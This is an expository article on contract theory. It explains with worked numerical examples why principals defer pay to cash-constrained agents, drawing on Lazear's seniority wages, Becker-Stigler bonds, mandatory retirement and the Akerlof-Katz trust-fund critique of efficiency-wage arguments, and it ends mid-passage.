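# Backloaded rewards in long-term contracts with cash-constrained agents

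## The contracting problem and why the timing of pay can matter

In contract theory, backloading means arranging a long-term contract so that the agent, the person who acts under it, is rewarded late. A young lawyer spends years on a salary before the firm makes her a partner. A would-be franchisee runs someone else's shop for little more than his costs, and may end up owning it. Economists have studied such arrangements since the late 1970s in models of employment, credit and investment. In these models the agent often has no money to put up as a guarantee of good behaviour, and future pay can serve as the guarantee instead.

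### The two parties and what divides them

The principal, such as an employer, lender or investor, offers the contract and pays. The agent acts under it and may shirk, misreport, default or leave. *Popular information* (Ellingsen, 2016), a plain-language account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the contracting problem to a conflict of interest combined with poor measurement. The conflict alone would do little harm. One measurement problem is hidden action, or moral hazard. For example, a fully insured driver may take less care, and the insurer cannot watch him drive. Another is private information. In *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026), an employer sees who comes to the office but not how burdensome the commute is for a given worker on a given morning. If neither problem existed, the principal could demand the efficient action, pay for it and reach the first best, the outcome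 that maximises total surplus when incentives are no obstacle.

Time enters through the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 today. Suppose that in period t the agent receives a wage wₜ and bears a cost cₜ, which may be money or effort. The agent's promised value is the discounted worth of everything the contract still holds:

Vₜ = (wₜ − cₜ) + δ(wₜ₊₁ − cₜ₊₁) + δ²(wₜ₊₂ − cₜ₊₂) + …

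or, more compactly, Vₜ = wₜ − cₜ + δVₜ₊₁. An employee two years short of a large retirement bonus has a high V, however ordinary this month's salary. P(V) denotes the most the principal can get while still delivering V to the agent. The pair is convenient because V condenses the whole history of the relationship into one number, and much of the theory consists of asking how that number should move.

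Any workable contract must meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that each party do at least as well inside the contract as outside it. For example, a nurse accepts a post only if it is at least as good as the one she has. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by complying as by deviating. A babysitter watches the child, for instance, because she values next week's booking more than an evening on the phone.

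Commitment is the ability to bind oneself now to later terms that one may then want to escape. For example, an employer who promises a bonus after ten years may regret the promise by the ninth year. Models differ on who has this ability. In Liu's model, the principal commits at the outset for the whole relationship. In Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2002), the principal must honour the current period's terms but can refuse to deal with the agent at the start of any later period, while the agent can break even the current terms.

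### Why an agent without money earns a rent

A rent is what the agent gets beyond the minimum they would accept to take the contract. In a one-period example, effort costs a salesman 10. He makes a sale with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.3 if he does not, and his alternative is worth nothing. Let b be his pay after a sale and f his pay after none. He works only if 0.5(b − f) is at least 10, so b must exceed f by at least 20. If the principal can fine him, she sets b = 14 and f = −6. His expected pay is then 10, which exactly covers his effort. If she cannot fine him, the best she can do is f = 0 and b = 20. His expected pay rises to 16, leaving him a rent of 6, which equals his expected pay if he does not work.

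The same pattern appears in control engineering. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) studies contracts with an agent who steers a physical system. The payment for results that suggest low effort is generally negative when fines are possible and zero when they are not. Without fines, the participation constraint no longer binds, but the incentive constraint still does.

An agent with enough money could avoid these problems by buying the business. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) calls this a franchise contract, in which a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average gains, pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the project earns. He then weighs costs and benefits as an owner would. *Stairway to Heaven or Highway to Hell* (Krishna and Taylor, 2011) computes the price for a firm whose running costs vary from period to period and are visible only to the agent.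 The price is one period's expected first-best surplus multiplied by 1/(1 − δ), so a shop with an expected surplus of 10 per period would cost 100 at δ = 0.9.

In Krishna and Taylor's model, the agent has private knowledge of costs and lacks cash. Removing either friction restores the first best. If the principal could see the costs, she would order the efficient output and reimburse the agent. If the agent had 100, he would buy the shop.

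### When the date of payment makes no difference

The timing of pay is irrelevant if the principal and the agent are both risk-neutral, discount at the same δ, and are bound to the contract until it ends, and if no incentive depends on when money arrives. The principal can then cut today's wage by x and add x/δ to the next one without changing the present value of pay for either side. For example, at δ = 0.9, three yearly wages of 100, starting today, have a present value of 100 + 90 + 81 = 271. A single payment of 271 today, or of about 334.6 at the third date, would be worth the same. Any two wage streams with equal present value are equivalent, so these assumptions don't predict when the agent will be paid.

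This argument depends on equal discounting. If the agent is less patient than the principal, the principal may gain by paying sooner, as calculations in *Sequential optimal contracting in continuous time* (2024) show for an agent with good alternatives. Risk-neutrality is not strictly necessary. In *Optimal Project Management*, Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) study a risk-averse agent whose effort on a long project is hidden, so the contract must motivate him to work. But the agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal, and his appetite for risk does not change with his wealth. The optimal contract then determines only the present value of the payments. The principal can pay the agent as his earnings accrue and let him save, or pay one lump sum when the project ends and let him borrow in the meantime. Paying as earnings accrue also removes the need for long-term commitment,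 consistent with a result proved by Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom (1990).

The lump sum in Bonatti and colleagues' contract can be negative after poor performance. The agent must then make a payment, which a cash-constrained agent may be unable to do.

Timing starts to matter once some incentive depends on what the agent still has to look forward to. Ray's employment example makes this visible in two lines. A worker can take the current wage and shirk. The employer finds out only at the end of the period, and from then on the worker gets an outside income of v per period. He therefore complies only if

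Vₜ ≥ wₜ + δv/(1 − δ).

Substituting wₜ − cₜ + δVₜ₊₁ for Vₜ gives

δVₜ₊₁ − δv/(1 − δ) ≥ cₜ.

Today's wage has dropped out. The worker keeps it whether he works or not, so it cannot deter him; only the future can. Take δ = 0.9, an effort cost of 45, v = 0, a wage of 100 today and a promised value of 40 from the next period on. By shirking the worker saves 45 and loses a future worth 36, so he shirks. Now let the employer move 9 of today's wage into the next period, where it becomes 10. The present value of his pay is the same as before, but the promised value is now 50, its loss would cost him 45, and he has just enough reason to work. (An employer who caught shirking in time to withhold today's wage could use that wage as a threat as well. The example turns on her finding out too late.)

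Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Dynamic Screening with Liquidity Constraints*, consider a supplier who reports his costs to a buyer over two periods. They show that the buyer can move any of his first-period profit to the second period at no loss to herself. He still has the same reasons to report truthfully, because for these "only total payments matter". Liu proves a similar result for any finite number of periods, and also shows that postponing pay makes the agent less inclined to quit along the way, since he has more to stay for. Paying the agent earlier carries no such guarantee. Most backloading results stem from this asymmetry, which also explains how withheld pay can act as a deposit that the agent never had to pay in.

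### Three ways of being short of money

Papers on this subject describe agents as cash-constrained, liquidity-constrained or protected by limited liability, but these terms do not always mean the same thing and cover at least three different conditions.

Limited liability means that payments can never be negative (wₜ ≥ 0), so the principal cannot fine the agent or demand a deposit. The strict cash constraint also rules out a loss in any single period (wₜ − cₜ ≥ 0). The agent cannot borrow or save, and so must live in each period on that period's income.

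In a simple example without discounting, a delivery driver spends 40 a week on fuel. A contract that pays him nothing in the first week and 90 in the second respects limited liability, because his pay is never negative, but it breaks the strict cash constraint, because he is 40 short in the first week. Paying 40 and then 50 satisfies both. A driver with access to credit could accept the first contract, borrow 40 and repay it from the 90, so the strict constraint makes sense only for someone who cannot borrow. But being unable to borrow or save can hurt the driver even when his pay covers his fuel each week. Under the 40-and-50 contract, he clears nothing in the first week and 10 in the second, and if he is risk-averse, he would rather clear 5 in each.

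Liu imposes only wₜ ≥ 0 and places this between the strict constraint and no constraint. Krishna and Taylor impose the strict form, as does Ray in his employment example, where pay must cover the disutility of the hours worked. The strict form is easier to defend when the cost is a fuel bill than when it is tiredness, because tiredness does not bankrupt anyone. Krähmer and Strausz adopt the bankruptcy interpretation. Their supplier has to break the contract whenever its terms would put him at a loss in the current period. They distinguish this from a right to quit, because a supplier who is merely free to quit may choose to bear a loss now for the sake of later gains, which a supplier without cash cannot do.

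Even the mildest of these restrictions constrains the contract before the payment date. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) studies a contract that pays once, at the end. Requiring that payment to be non-negative is equivalent to keeping the agent's expected wage at or above zero at every earlier date.

### Two meanings of backloading

"Backloading" can mean that the agent earns money early and receives it late. It can also mean that the promised value V rises as the relationship goes on. The two senses are easy to confuse because late payment usually makes V rise over time, but V can rise even when wages stay flat.

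Take a trainee on a wage of 50 in every period, for good. For two periods the work is heavy and costs her 50. After that she has the knack of it, and it costs her 40. With δ = 0.9:

| Period | Wage | Cost | Net gain | Promised value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 and every later period | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

From period 2 on, she gains 10 per period forever, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. That prospect is worth 90 one period earlier and 81 two periods earlier, so she has more to lose each period until then, even though her wages show no backloading. Conversely, if her wage rose from 50 to 60 while her cost rose from 40 to 50, she would still gain 10 in each period, and V would stay at 100 despite the rising wage.

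Much of the theory concerns V. In Ray's employment example with the strict cash constraint, early wages just cover the cost of effort, so the worker receives money from the start but gets the surplus only later. Krishna and Taylor state explicitly that their contract backloads rent, which they define as cash payments net of costs.

Paying the worker late is often only one of several equally good schedules. Liu solves his model as if all the money were paid at the end, because that simplifies the mathematics, and then shows that the principal can pay some of it earlier. Once she has held back a large enough sum, she can start paying the worker regularly, for instance his average cost in each period, as long as she keeps that sum back until the end. A contract that pays a monthly salary may therefore still be backloaded.

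Economists have given three main reasons for backloading rewards. Edward Lazear's is to deter misconduct, since a worker who has well-paid years ahead of him has a reason not to cheat now. For Milton Harris and Bengt Holmström, the purpose is insurance. Their worker neither shirks nor lies, but he dislikes uncertain pay and may leave whenever another employer offers more. The protection a firm can afford to give him is a wage that rises after good news and never falls after bad news. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall study agreements that no court enforces, such as one between a foreign investor and a government that has the power to seize the plant. The government refrains from seizing it only while the future gains from the agreement are worth more to it than the plant.

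## How a reward held back can motivate more than once

Lazear's motive for backloading, to deter misconduct, is the easiest to study with numbers, and two periods of work are enough. The principal sees only success or failure, not the agent's effort, and limited liability rules out fines. We start with a single period because a longer contract can save on the rent the agent earns there.

### The rent in a single period

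The salesman's rent in the earlier one-period example is an instance of a general formula. Let effort cost the agent c, and let him succeed with probability p if he works and with a lower probability q if he does not. His outside alternative is worth nothing, and without fines the principal again does best to pay him only for success. A bonus of b makes him work if

pb − c ≥ qb,

so she sets b = c/(p − q). His expected pay is then pc/(p − q), and subtracting the cost of effort leaves

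rent = pc/(p − q) − c = qc/(p − q).

The rent again equals an idle agent's expected pay, which is the bonus times q, the probability that an idle agent succeeds. If q were 0, success would prove effort and the rent would be zero.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, derive the same formula and then consider an agent who has some wealth to lose. Each unit he can forfeit after a failure reduces the rent by one unit, until none is left. They also show that the rent leads the principal to ask for effort too rarely. If c = 1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it is worth its cost whenever a success is worth more than 2.5. But the principal has to pay 2 in expectation to get it, so she asks for it only when a success is worth more than 5.

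Economists usually trace the analysis of limited liability to two earlier articles. In Sappington (1983), *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, the agent signs first, then learns how productive conditions are, and then chooses how much to produce. If the principal could hold him to any loss, a franchise contract would reach the first best. Sappington instead lets him walk away without penalty once he has seen the conditions. In his numerical example, producing x costs the agent x² in bad conditions and x²/4 in good ones, and the two are equally likely. The efficient output is 0.5 in bad conditions and 2 in good ones. The principal still asks for 2 in good conditions, but only 2/7, about 0.29, in bad ones. An agent in good conditions can pretend that they are bad, and he gains more by pretending when the output required in bad conditions is larger, so the principal lowers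 that output to reduce his rent.

In *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, Innes (1990) has the agent choose his effort before the outcome is known, as in the example here, but allows for many levels of earnings. If both sides are risk-neutral and the investor's return can never fall as earnings rise, the best contract is debt. The agent gets nothing until he has repaid the investor and keeps everything above that, so he is rewarded only when earnings are high. Laffont and Martimort drop the restriction on the investor's return and find that the investor should pay the agent only for the outcome that is the strongest evidence of effort.

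With two periods, the reward can depend on two successes in a row. An agent who works in both periods is four times as likely to achieve this as one who idles in both (0.64 against 0.16), while working only doubles the chance of success in a single period (0.8 against 0.4).

### Two periods and a single reward

As before, c = 1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4. A success is worth 6 to the principal, and there is no discounting (δ = 1). The outcome of one period does not affect the chance of success in the next.

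Suppose first that the principal treats the periods separately. She pays 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5 for each success. The agent works in both periods, so the principal expects 1.6 successes, worth 9.6. She expects to pay out 4.0 and keep 5.6. Subtracting the agent's disutility of effort, which totals 2, from the expected pay leaves the agent a rent of 2, or 1 per period.

Now let her pay nothing until the end, and then pay W only if both periods succeeded. After a first success, the agent works again if 0.8W − 1 ≥ 0.4W, so W must be at least 2.5. The first period is more demanding. A first success gives him a prospect worth 0.8W − 1 and a first failure gives him nothing, so he works at the start only if

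0.4 × (0.8W − 1) ≥ 1.

The prospect must therefore be worth at least 2.5, which gives W = 4.375. After a first failure the reward is out of reach. He stays on unpaid, since his alternative is worth nothing either, and makes no effort. The agent has five plans to choose from that could make sense or tempt him:

| The agent's plan | Expected pay | Expected effort cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
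| Work first; work again only after a success | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Idle first; work after a success | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Work first; idle afterwards | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Idle throughout | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Work throughout, even after a failure | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

No plan beats the one the principal wants, and a trifle more pay would break the tie with the second row. She pays 2.8 in expectation instead of 4.0. Her expected output falls a little, to 9.12, because an agent who failed in the first period succeeds in the second only by luck. Her profit rises from 5.6 to 6.32. (Even if he walked out after a first failure and produced nothing, she would keep 5.84.)

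If the agent had 2 to start with, the principal would not need to hold back the reward. He could pay her the 2 as a deposit and recover it only through bonuses of 2.5 per success. He would work in both periods and just break even, and she would keep 5.6 + 2 = 7.6. This is the first best, since each of the two periods yields output worth 4.8 less effort costing 1. Holding back the reward recovers 0.72 of the 2 she loses when he cannot pay a deposit.

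### Where the saving comes from

Write V_S for the agent's promised value just after a first success, counting any bonus for that success, and V_F for his promised value after a first failure. He works in the first period only if V_S exceeds V_F by c/(p − q), which is 2.5 here. When the gap is exactly that, the whole contract is worth

V_F + qc/(p − q)

to him at the outset. The second term is the one-period rent, and V_F is whatever he can still expect after failing. With separate bonuses, he keeps a second-period job worth 1 even after a failure, so he collects two rents. With the deferred reward, V_F is 0 and he collects one.

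To make the agent work in period two, the principal has to leave him a rent of at least 1 in that period. But she can reserve the second-period job for agents who succeeded in period one, so that the chance of getting it is part of the reward for the first success. The same rent then motivates work in both periods. It never exceeds the reward needed for the first success, because that success must be worth c/(p − q) to the agent and the second-period rent is only a fraction q of that.

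*Wall Street occupations* (Axelson and Bond, 2013) bases a theory of bankers' pay on this reuse of rewards. Employees in the model start with no money, work for two periods and choose how hard to work. The reward an employee expects after succeeding in the first period motivates him in both. When each employee handles a lot of capital, the best contract is up-or-out, meaning that young bankers move up if they succeed and leave finance if they fail. For jobs with moderate sums at stake, a long contract can remove the advantage bankers would otherwise have over equally able people elsewhere, but Axelson and Bond find that when the sums are large enough, the advantage remains even under the best long contract.

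The principal doesn't have to hold back all of the pay. She could pay 1.5 straight after a first success and 2.5 after a second. A first success would again be worth 2.5 to the agent, because he would get 1.5 in cash and a second period worth 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1. Her expected cost would still be 0.8 × (1.5 + 0.8 × 2.5) = 2.8. She can also choose any split between this one and paying everything after the second success. But if she paid more than 1.5 early without raising the total, the second bonus would fall below 2.5 and the agent would stop working once he had the first. The 1.5-and-2.5 version is still backloaded, because an agent who fails in the first period never gets the offer of 2.5, although an outsider would see an ordinary bonus scheme with a raise.

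*Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on two-period problems of this kind. The findings support the theory that principals can gain by making later pay depend on earlier results, even though the two tasks are technologically independent.

### What bad luck costs

The saving depends on leaving the agent with nothing after a first failure. If the principal wants effort after a failure too, V_F must be at least 1, so V_S must be at least 3.5 and the contract is worth at least 2 to the agent. She could, for instance, pay 5.625 after two successes and 2.5 after a failure followed by a success. Her expected cost would be 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0, the same as with separate bonuses, so deferral alone saves nothing here.

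Her gain of 0.72 is what remains of her savings after a loss of output. She saves a rent of 1, plus 0.2 in effort she no longer has to compensate, since one working agent in five fails and then idles. That idleness loses her 0.2 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.48 of output. The loss grows with the value of a success, and at a value of 15 it equals her savings. Above that, she does better to keep everyone working and pay both rents.

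When a success is worth little to the principal, a deferred reward can bring about effort that would not otherwise happen. If a success is worth 4, separate bonuses leave her 2.4, less than the 3.2 she gets if she pays nothing and the agent stays idle. The deferred reward leaves her 3.28, even though it wastes effort after bad luck.

The waste arises because the agent sees the first result before he decides whether to work on the second task. Laffont and Martimort analyse an agent who performs two tasks at the same time and gets paid only if both succeed. With the numbers used here, their formula gives a reward of about 4.17 and an expected cost of about 2.67. The agent works on both tasks because he cannot know that one has already failed, and the principal keeps about 6.93. A principal who could hide the first result until the end would keep the same amount.

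The principal also has to keep to the contract after a first failure, even though both sides would then gain from replacing it. A new bonus of 2.5 would give her 2.8 from the second period instead of 2.4, and the agent would gain 1. But if the agent expects this change, V_F = 1 from the start, and the principal's cost goes back to 4.0. Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2012), in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, study this problem in a two-period model where the agent can vary his effort. They find that with full commitment, the best contract induces more effort after a success than after a failure. If the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a project can be "too good" to be financed.

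In the example, too, the principal can earn less when a success is worth more. If a success is worth 4.9, she would get 1.92 from rehiring a failed agent on new terms and 1.96 from leaving him idle. Her threat to leave him idle is therefore credible, and she earns about 4.65 over the two periods. If a success is worth 5.1, she would rehire him on new terms, he knows it, and she earns only 4.16. An investor facing a set-up cost of 4.5 would therefore fund the project only if a success were worth the lower amount.

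When a salesperson has a bad first quarter, can no longer reach the half-year target and stops trying, the bonus plan may still be the best one for the firm, although its design usually gets the blame. Jerath and Long (2020) show this in *Multiperiod contracting and salesperson effort profiles*, which models a firm and a risk-neutral salesperson with limited liability over two independent periods. Under some conditions, the firm's best contract rewards every level of sales and the salesperson works throughout. Under others, it pays only for the highest possible sales, and effort becomes uneven. The salesperson may then "give up" after a bad start or make a late burst of effort. They also find that "resting on laurels", or slackening after a good start, can be optimal for the firm.

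The firm in Jerath and Long's model weighs expected demand against what it pays per unit of demand. In the two-period example, separate bonuses produce 1.6 successes at 2.50 each, and the deferred reward produces 1.52 at about 1.84 each. The principal accepts slightly fewer sales because each one costs much less. Resting on laurels is harder to explain with this example. The agent must receive 2.5 in value after a first success anyway, so effort is cheapest for the principal at that point, and she always wants it. When the two periods are linked, for example because a salesperson can shift orders from one to the other, Jerath and Long find that all three patterns can be optimal even under a series of short contracts. A slack quarter is therefore weak evidence that a bonus plan has failed, though it doesn't prove that the plan is good either.

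Stretching the same scheme over many periods makes it too harsh. Suppose the agent receives 1.5 for each success before the last period and 2.5 for a success in the last, but loses everything still to come at his first failure. His rent stays at 1 however long the contract runs. But he has only about a 13% chance of still working in the tenth period, because he must first succeed nine times in a row. Long financial contracts are less harsh because the value promised to the agent rises and falls with his results, so one failure need not end the contract.

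In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon*, a risk-averse agent works towards a fixed deadline but still has a positive probability of stopping before he reaches it. The principal starts him with a promised value above his outside option, the least he would accept, so that early bad luck does not remove his reason to work. This premium is larger in longer contracts.

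### When shirking itself comes to light

In all of these cases, the principal punishes failure because she cannot observe shirking, and a fifth of the agents who work in the first period fail anyway. The calculation changes if she can observe shirking.

Suppose now that the evidence of effort comes from an inspector rather than from results. The inspector visits at the end of each period, catches an idle agent half the time and never accuses one who has worked. In a single period, the principal promises a wage w unless the inspector catches the agent. The agent works if w − 1 ≥ 0.5w, so w must be at least 2. At that wage he again earns a rent of 1, and two separate contracts again cost 4.0 and leave the principal 5.6.

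Now suppose the principal promises a single payment of 3 at the end of the second period, which the agent forfeits if the inspector catches him idling in either period. If he works in both periods, he gains 3 − 2 = 1. If he idles in the first and works in the second unless caught, he gains 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. Idling in both gives him 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and working in the first and idling in the second gives him 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. So he works in both periods, whatever his results. The principal pays 3 and keeps 6.6, saving one of the two rents without losing any output.

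The threat now costs her nothing because she never has to carry it out. Only an agent who idles can lose the 3, and no agent idles under this contract. An agent who works and fails keeps his full prospects, so he still has a reason to work in the second period, and the two parties have nothing to renegotiate after a failure.

With an inspector who caught every idle agent, the principal could pay just 2 and keep 7.6, as much as with the deposit. If the inspector also reported at once, she could pay 1 at the end of each period without deferring anything. Deferring pay becomes useful again when the evidence arrives late, because pay the agent has already received cannot deter him, as in Ray's employment example. An employer who catches shirking only now and then over a worker's long career is in much the same position, and withholds pay through a wage that rises with seniority.

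## Lazear's wage profile and the missing deposit

Lazear's account of seniority pay has a forerunner in the economics of bribery. Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) considers agents who enforce the law, and Olken's *Corruption Lecture* sets out the choice facing such an agent, for instance a police officer or an auditor. He profits from a bribe if it goes undetected, but if he is caught, he loses his post and earns what he can elsewhere. Dismissal punishes him only if the post is worth more than his next job.

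Becker and Stigler's remedy is a deposit, or bond, that the officer pays when he takes up the post. He earns interest on it while he serves and gets it back at retirement, but forfeits it if his superiors catch him taking bribes. Lazear (1986), in *Incentive Contracts*, gives the example of a politician who posts a large bond on taking office.

Suppose bribes are worth g = 45 a year to the officer, his superiors have a λ = 1/4 chance of finding out by the end of the year, and he could earn 100 a year elsewhere. At δ = 0.9, money earns about 11 per cent interest, so a bond of 180 grows to 200 in a year. An officer who takes bribes has a one-in-four chance of losing that 200, which is worth 180 today. His expected loss is therefore 45, equal to the value of the bribes. In general, the bond must be at least g/λ to deter bribery.

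The state then pays him 120 a year, of which 20 is interest, and returns his deposit of 180 when he retires. He earns no rent, because his deposit paid in full for the interest and the retirement payment, though he looks overpaid to an outsider. If he had no savings for a deposit and the state still made the same payments, he would earn a rent of 180.

### A deposit paid out of wages

Edward Lazear described how a worker can build up the bond on the job in two articles, *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) and *Agency, Earnings Profiles, Productivity, and Hours Restrictions* (1981). The worker earns less than he produces when young and more when old. Lazear later summarised the difficulty as being that a worker near retirement has little to fear from dismissal. A wage that rises with age, together with a pension that he loses on misconduct, gives him something to lose until he retires.

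Mukoyama (2005), in *Models of Wage Dynamics*, presents a simplified version of Lazear's model. The employer commits to a wage schedule, always detects cheating, and can dismiss a worker who cheats. Employers compete for workers, so a worker's wages over his career add up to what he produces. At every date, honest work must be worth at least as much to him as cheating once and then working elsewhere.

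In Mukoyama's version, a worker who cheats also loses the current wage. If the employer finds out only after paying it, the condition from Ray's employment example applies instead. Without discounting, it becomes

Vₜ₊₁ − Uₜ₊₁ ≥ g,

where Uₜ₊₁ is what he could earn elsewhere from the next year on and g is the gain from shirking.

Suppose a worker in a three-year job produces 100 a year and could earn 100 a year elsewhere. Shirking is worth 30 to him, whether in stolen goods or in less effort. The employer pays wages of 70, 100 and 100, and then a pension of 30.

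| Year | Output | Wage | Still to come if he is honest (V) | Still to come if he is dismissed (U) | Loss from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 230 | 200 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Each year the worker would gain 30 by shirking and lose 30 if dismissed, so he has just enough reason to work. The employer pays out 300 in all and receives output worth 300. At the start, the job is worth 300 to the worker, which is what he could earn elsewhere, so he gets no rent. The 30 missing from his first wage is his deposit, which he gets back through the pension.

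Other schedules would also work. Wages of 70, 90 and 110 with a pension of 30 also add up to 300 and leave him with at least 30 to lose each year. The employer could also pay nothing for three years and 300 at the end. Mukoyama reproduces a diagram from Lazear's 1979 article that shows a rising wage, a severance payment, a pension and a Becker-Stigler bond as alternative paths. Lazear's theory therefore explains why some pay comes late, but it doesn't determine the shape of the wage profile without further assumptions.

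### Why the job has to end on a fixed date

In 1979, Lazear asked why so many employers made people retire at a set age. He used "mandatory retirement" to mean that the contract has a definite end date, when the worker would like to stay at his current wage but the employer will not keep him at that wage.

A rising wage produces this conflict. Suppose wages follow the schedule of 70, 90 and 110, and by the fourth year the worker's free time is worth 105 to him. He would still produce only 100, so it is efficient for him to stop. But at a wage of 110 he would gain 5 by staying, and the employer would lose 10 for every extra year. The employer can afford to pay 110 in the third year only because she knows when the payments will end.

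The same gap between pay and output distorts the choice of hours. A worker who earns more per hour than he produces wants to work too many hours, and a junior worker who earns less than he produces wants to work too few. The employer therefore has to set hours as well as pay, and Lazear treats mandatory retirement as the extreme case of this restriction.

A pension can also give the worker a reason to leave. In *Pensions as Severance Pay*, Lazear points out that a pension works like severance pay if its total value falls with later retirement, since a worker who stays gives up some of it. If the pension of 30 dropped to 24 for anyone who stayed a fourth year, the worker in the example would lose 6 in pension to gain 5 by staying, so he would leave voluntarily.

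Employers in the United States could set any retirement age until 1967. Epstein and MacLane write in *Keep Mandatory Retirement for Tenured Faculty* that an act of that year protected workers aged 40 to 65 from age discrimination, and that Congress raised the upper limit to 70 in 1978. A later law banned mandatory retirement in most cases. In Lazear's theory, such a ban gives one generation of older workers a windfall and then harms everyone, because employers will no longer offer contracts they cannot end.

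Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, disputes the premise that these contracts were efficient. He argues that if deposits cost nothing to arrange, employers would demand enormous ones and spend nothing on monitoring. In fact, employers spend a good deal on monitoring and still suffer theft. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites a conservative estimate that employee theft cost American businesses 15 to 25 billion dollars a year in the 1980s. Deposits must therefore be costly, for example because workers are less patient than employers.

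Lang shows that a costly deposit makes the employer end the job too early. Let the worker discount the future at a yearly rate i and the employer at a lower rate r. The employer ends the contract when the worker's yearly output still exceeds the value of his time and effort by

(i − r)g / (λ(1 + r)).

For the officer, with g = 45, λ = 1/4, i = 10 per cent and r = 5 per cent, the gap is about 8.6. It arises because another year of work means holding his deposit of 180 for another year, and he requires 10 per cent on it when it is worth only 5 per cent to the employer. Lang does not conclude that legislators should change hours or retirement ages, because the contract is already the best available given what deposits cost. They could help by making deposits cheaper, for instance by guaranteeing pensions against the employer's bankruptcy.

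Lazear also identifies a case in which no retirement age is needed. If output, effort and the value of free time stay constant over a career, the best contract consists of a low first wage or a deposit, then a flat wage, and finally a pension, as in the pattern of 70, 100, 100 and 30. The employer loses nothing if the worker stays a fourth year at 100, so she does not care when he leaves. Deferred pay therefore explains mandatory retirement only if pay also exceeds what the worker adds by staying and he still prefers the job to leisure. Later evidence on retirement is mixed. *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) rejects one of the theory's main implications about early retirement.

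### When the first wage would have to be negative

Now suppose shirking is worth 250 instead of 30, as it might be for a warehouse manager with the keys to the stock, and everything else stays the same. After the first year's wage, the worker's remaining pay must total 450, which is the 200 he could earn elsewhere plus another 250 to keep him from shirking. If his pay is to total 300, the first wage must be −150.

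A worker with savings could accept this. He would pay in 150, work the first year for nothing, receive 100 in each of the next two years and collect 250 at the end. A worker without savings cannot pay in the 150, and under limited liability his first wage cannot be negative. His total pay is then at least 450, which leaves him a rent of 150. Paying him later would not reduce this rent, because even if the employer also held back the second and third wages, pay after the first year would still have to total 450.

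No employer would pay 450 for an output of 300. As in the one-period case, the rent rules out some worthwhile work. The job is worth doing if the worker produces more than 100 a year, but an employer will offer it only if he produces at least 150. A longer job lowers the output required each year, because the rent is 150 however long the job lasts. Over a thirty-year career, 105 a year would be enough.

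### Carmichael's objection and the empty trust fund

Both versions of the example bear on a 1980s dispute among labour economists over efficiency wages. These are wages above the market-clearing level, the level at which everyone who wants a job at the going wage can find one. An employer may pay them so that her workers have something to lose if they are dismissed. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, show that if employers cannot observe effort without cost, some unemployment is necessary in equilibrium. Without it, a dismissed worker could immediately start an identical job, so the threat of dismissal would not deter him from shirking.

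Lorne Carmichael objected in 1985 that employers could sell the jobs. If a job is worth more than unemployment, people without work will offer to pay for it, and the fee will rise until the last person to pay is indifferent between taking the job and staying unemployed. Nobody is then involuntarily unemployed. The argument can hold even for workers with little money if they are risk-averse enough, because giving up their last savings hurts them so much that even a small fee leaves them no better off with the job. A poor worker who is close to risk-neutral is a harder case, because the little he can pay may not be enough to stop him shirking.

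Employers charge such fees so seldom that a newspaper reported it when, in 1986, the airline TWA asked trainee flight attendants for between 250 and 1,000 dollars towards a course. Defenders of the objection replied that a rising wage serves the same purpose as a fee, and Lang reports that sceptics of efficiency wages, including Carmichael, cited Lazear's contracts as evidence. On this view the market clears, and the worker makes his deposit implicitly by accepting low starting pay.

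Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, call this a "folk argument" and show that it usually fails. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (1989), their shorter version of the paper, defines a worker's trust fund as the wages he has earned but not yet received, plus interest. He loses the fund if the employer catches him shirking. With market-clearing pay and no deposit, the fund is empty on the first day, so he has nothing to lose and shirks.

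A low first wage was enough in the three-year job with a temptation of 30, but it is not enough in Akerlof and Katz's model, because the worker decides at different times. In the three-year job, he makes one choice for the whole year, and the employer has already held back 30 by the time she discovers it. In Akerlof and Katz's model, he can choose again at every moment, and the employer may take years to catch him.

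Their worker has a career of n years, could earn v a year elsewhere and gains g a year by shirking. The employer catches a shirker at a rate of λ a year. Over a very short time dt, he gains g·dt by shirking and has a chance λ·dt of losing his fund. He works only if

λ·dt × fund ≥ g·dt, or fund ≥ g/λ.

The dt cancels, so even to deter an hour's idleness, the worker must stand to lose a sum as large as Becker and Stigler's bond. With v = 100, g = 20 and λ = 0.2, the fund must be g/λ = 100, a full year's pay. Withholding the worker's entire first day's wage would add less than 1 to it.

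### Why the employer pays the premium

The employer can wait for the fund to fill, or she can put money into it herself. Akerlof and Katz let her add a premium x to a lifetime's market pay and hold back everything until retirement. After t years the fund contains vt + x, so the worker shirks until it reaches g/λ. If x is smaller than g/λ, this takes

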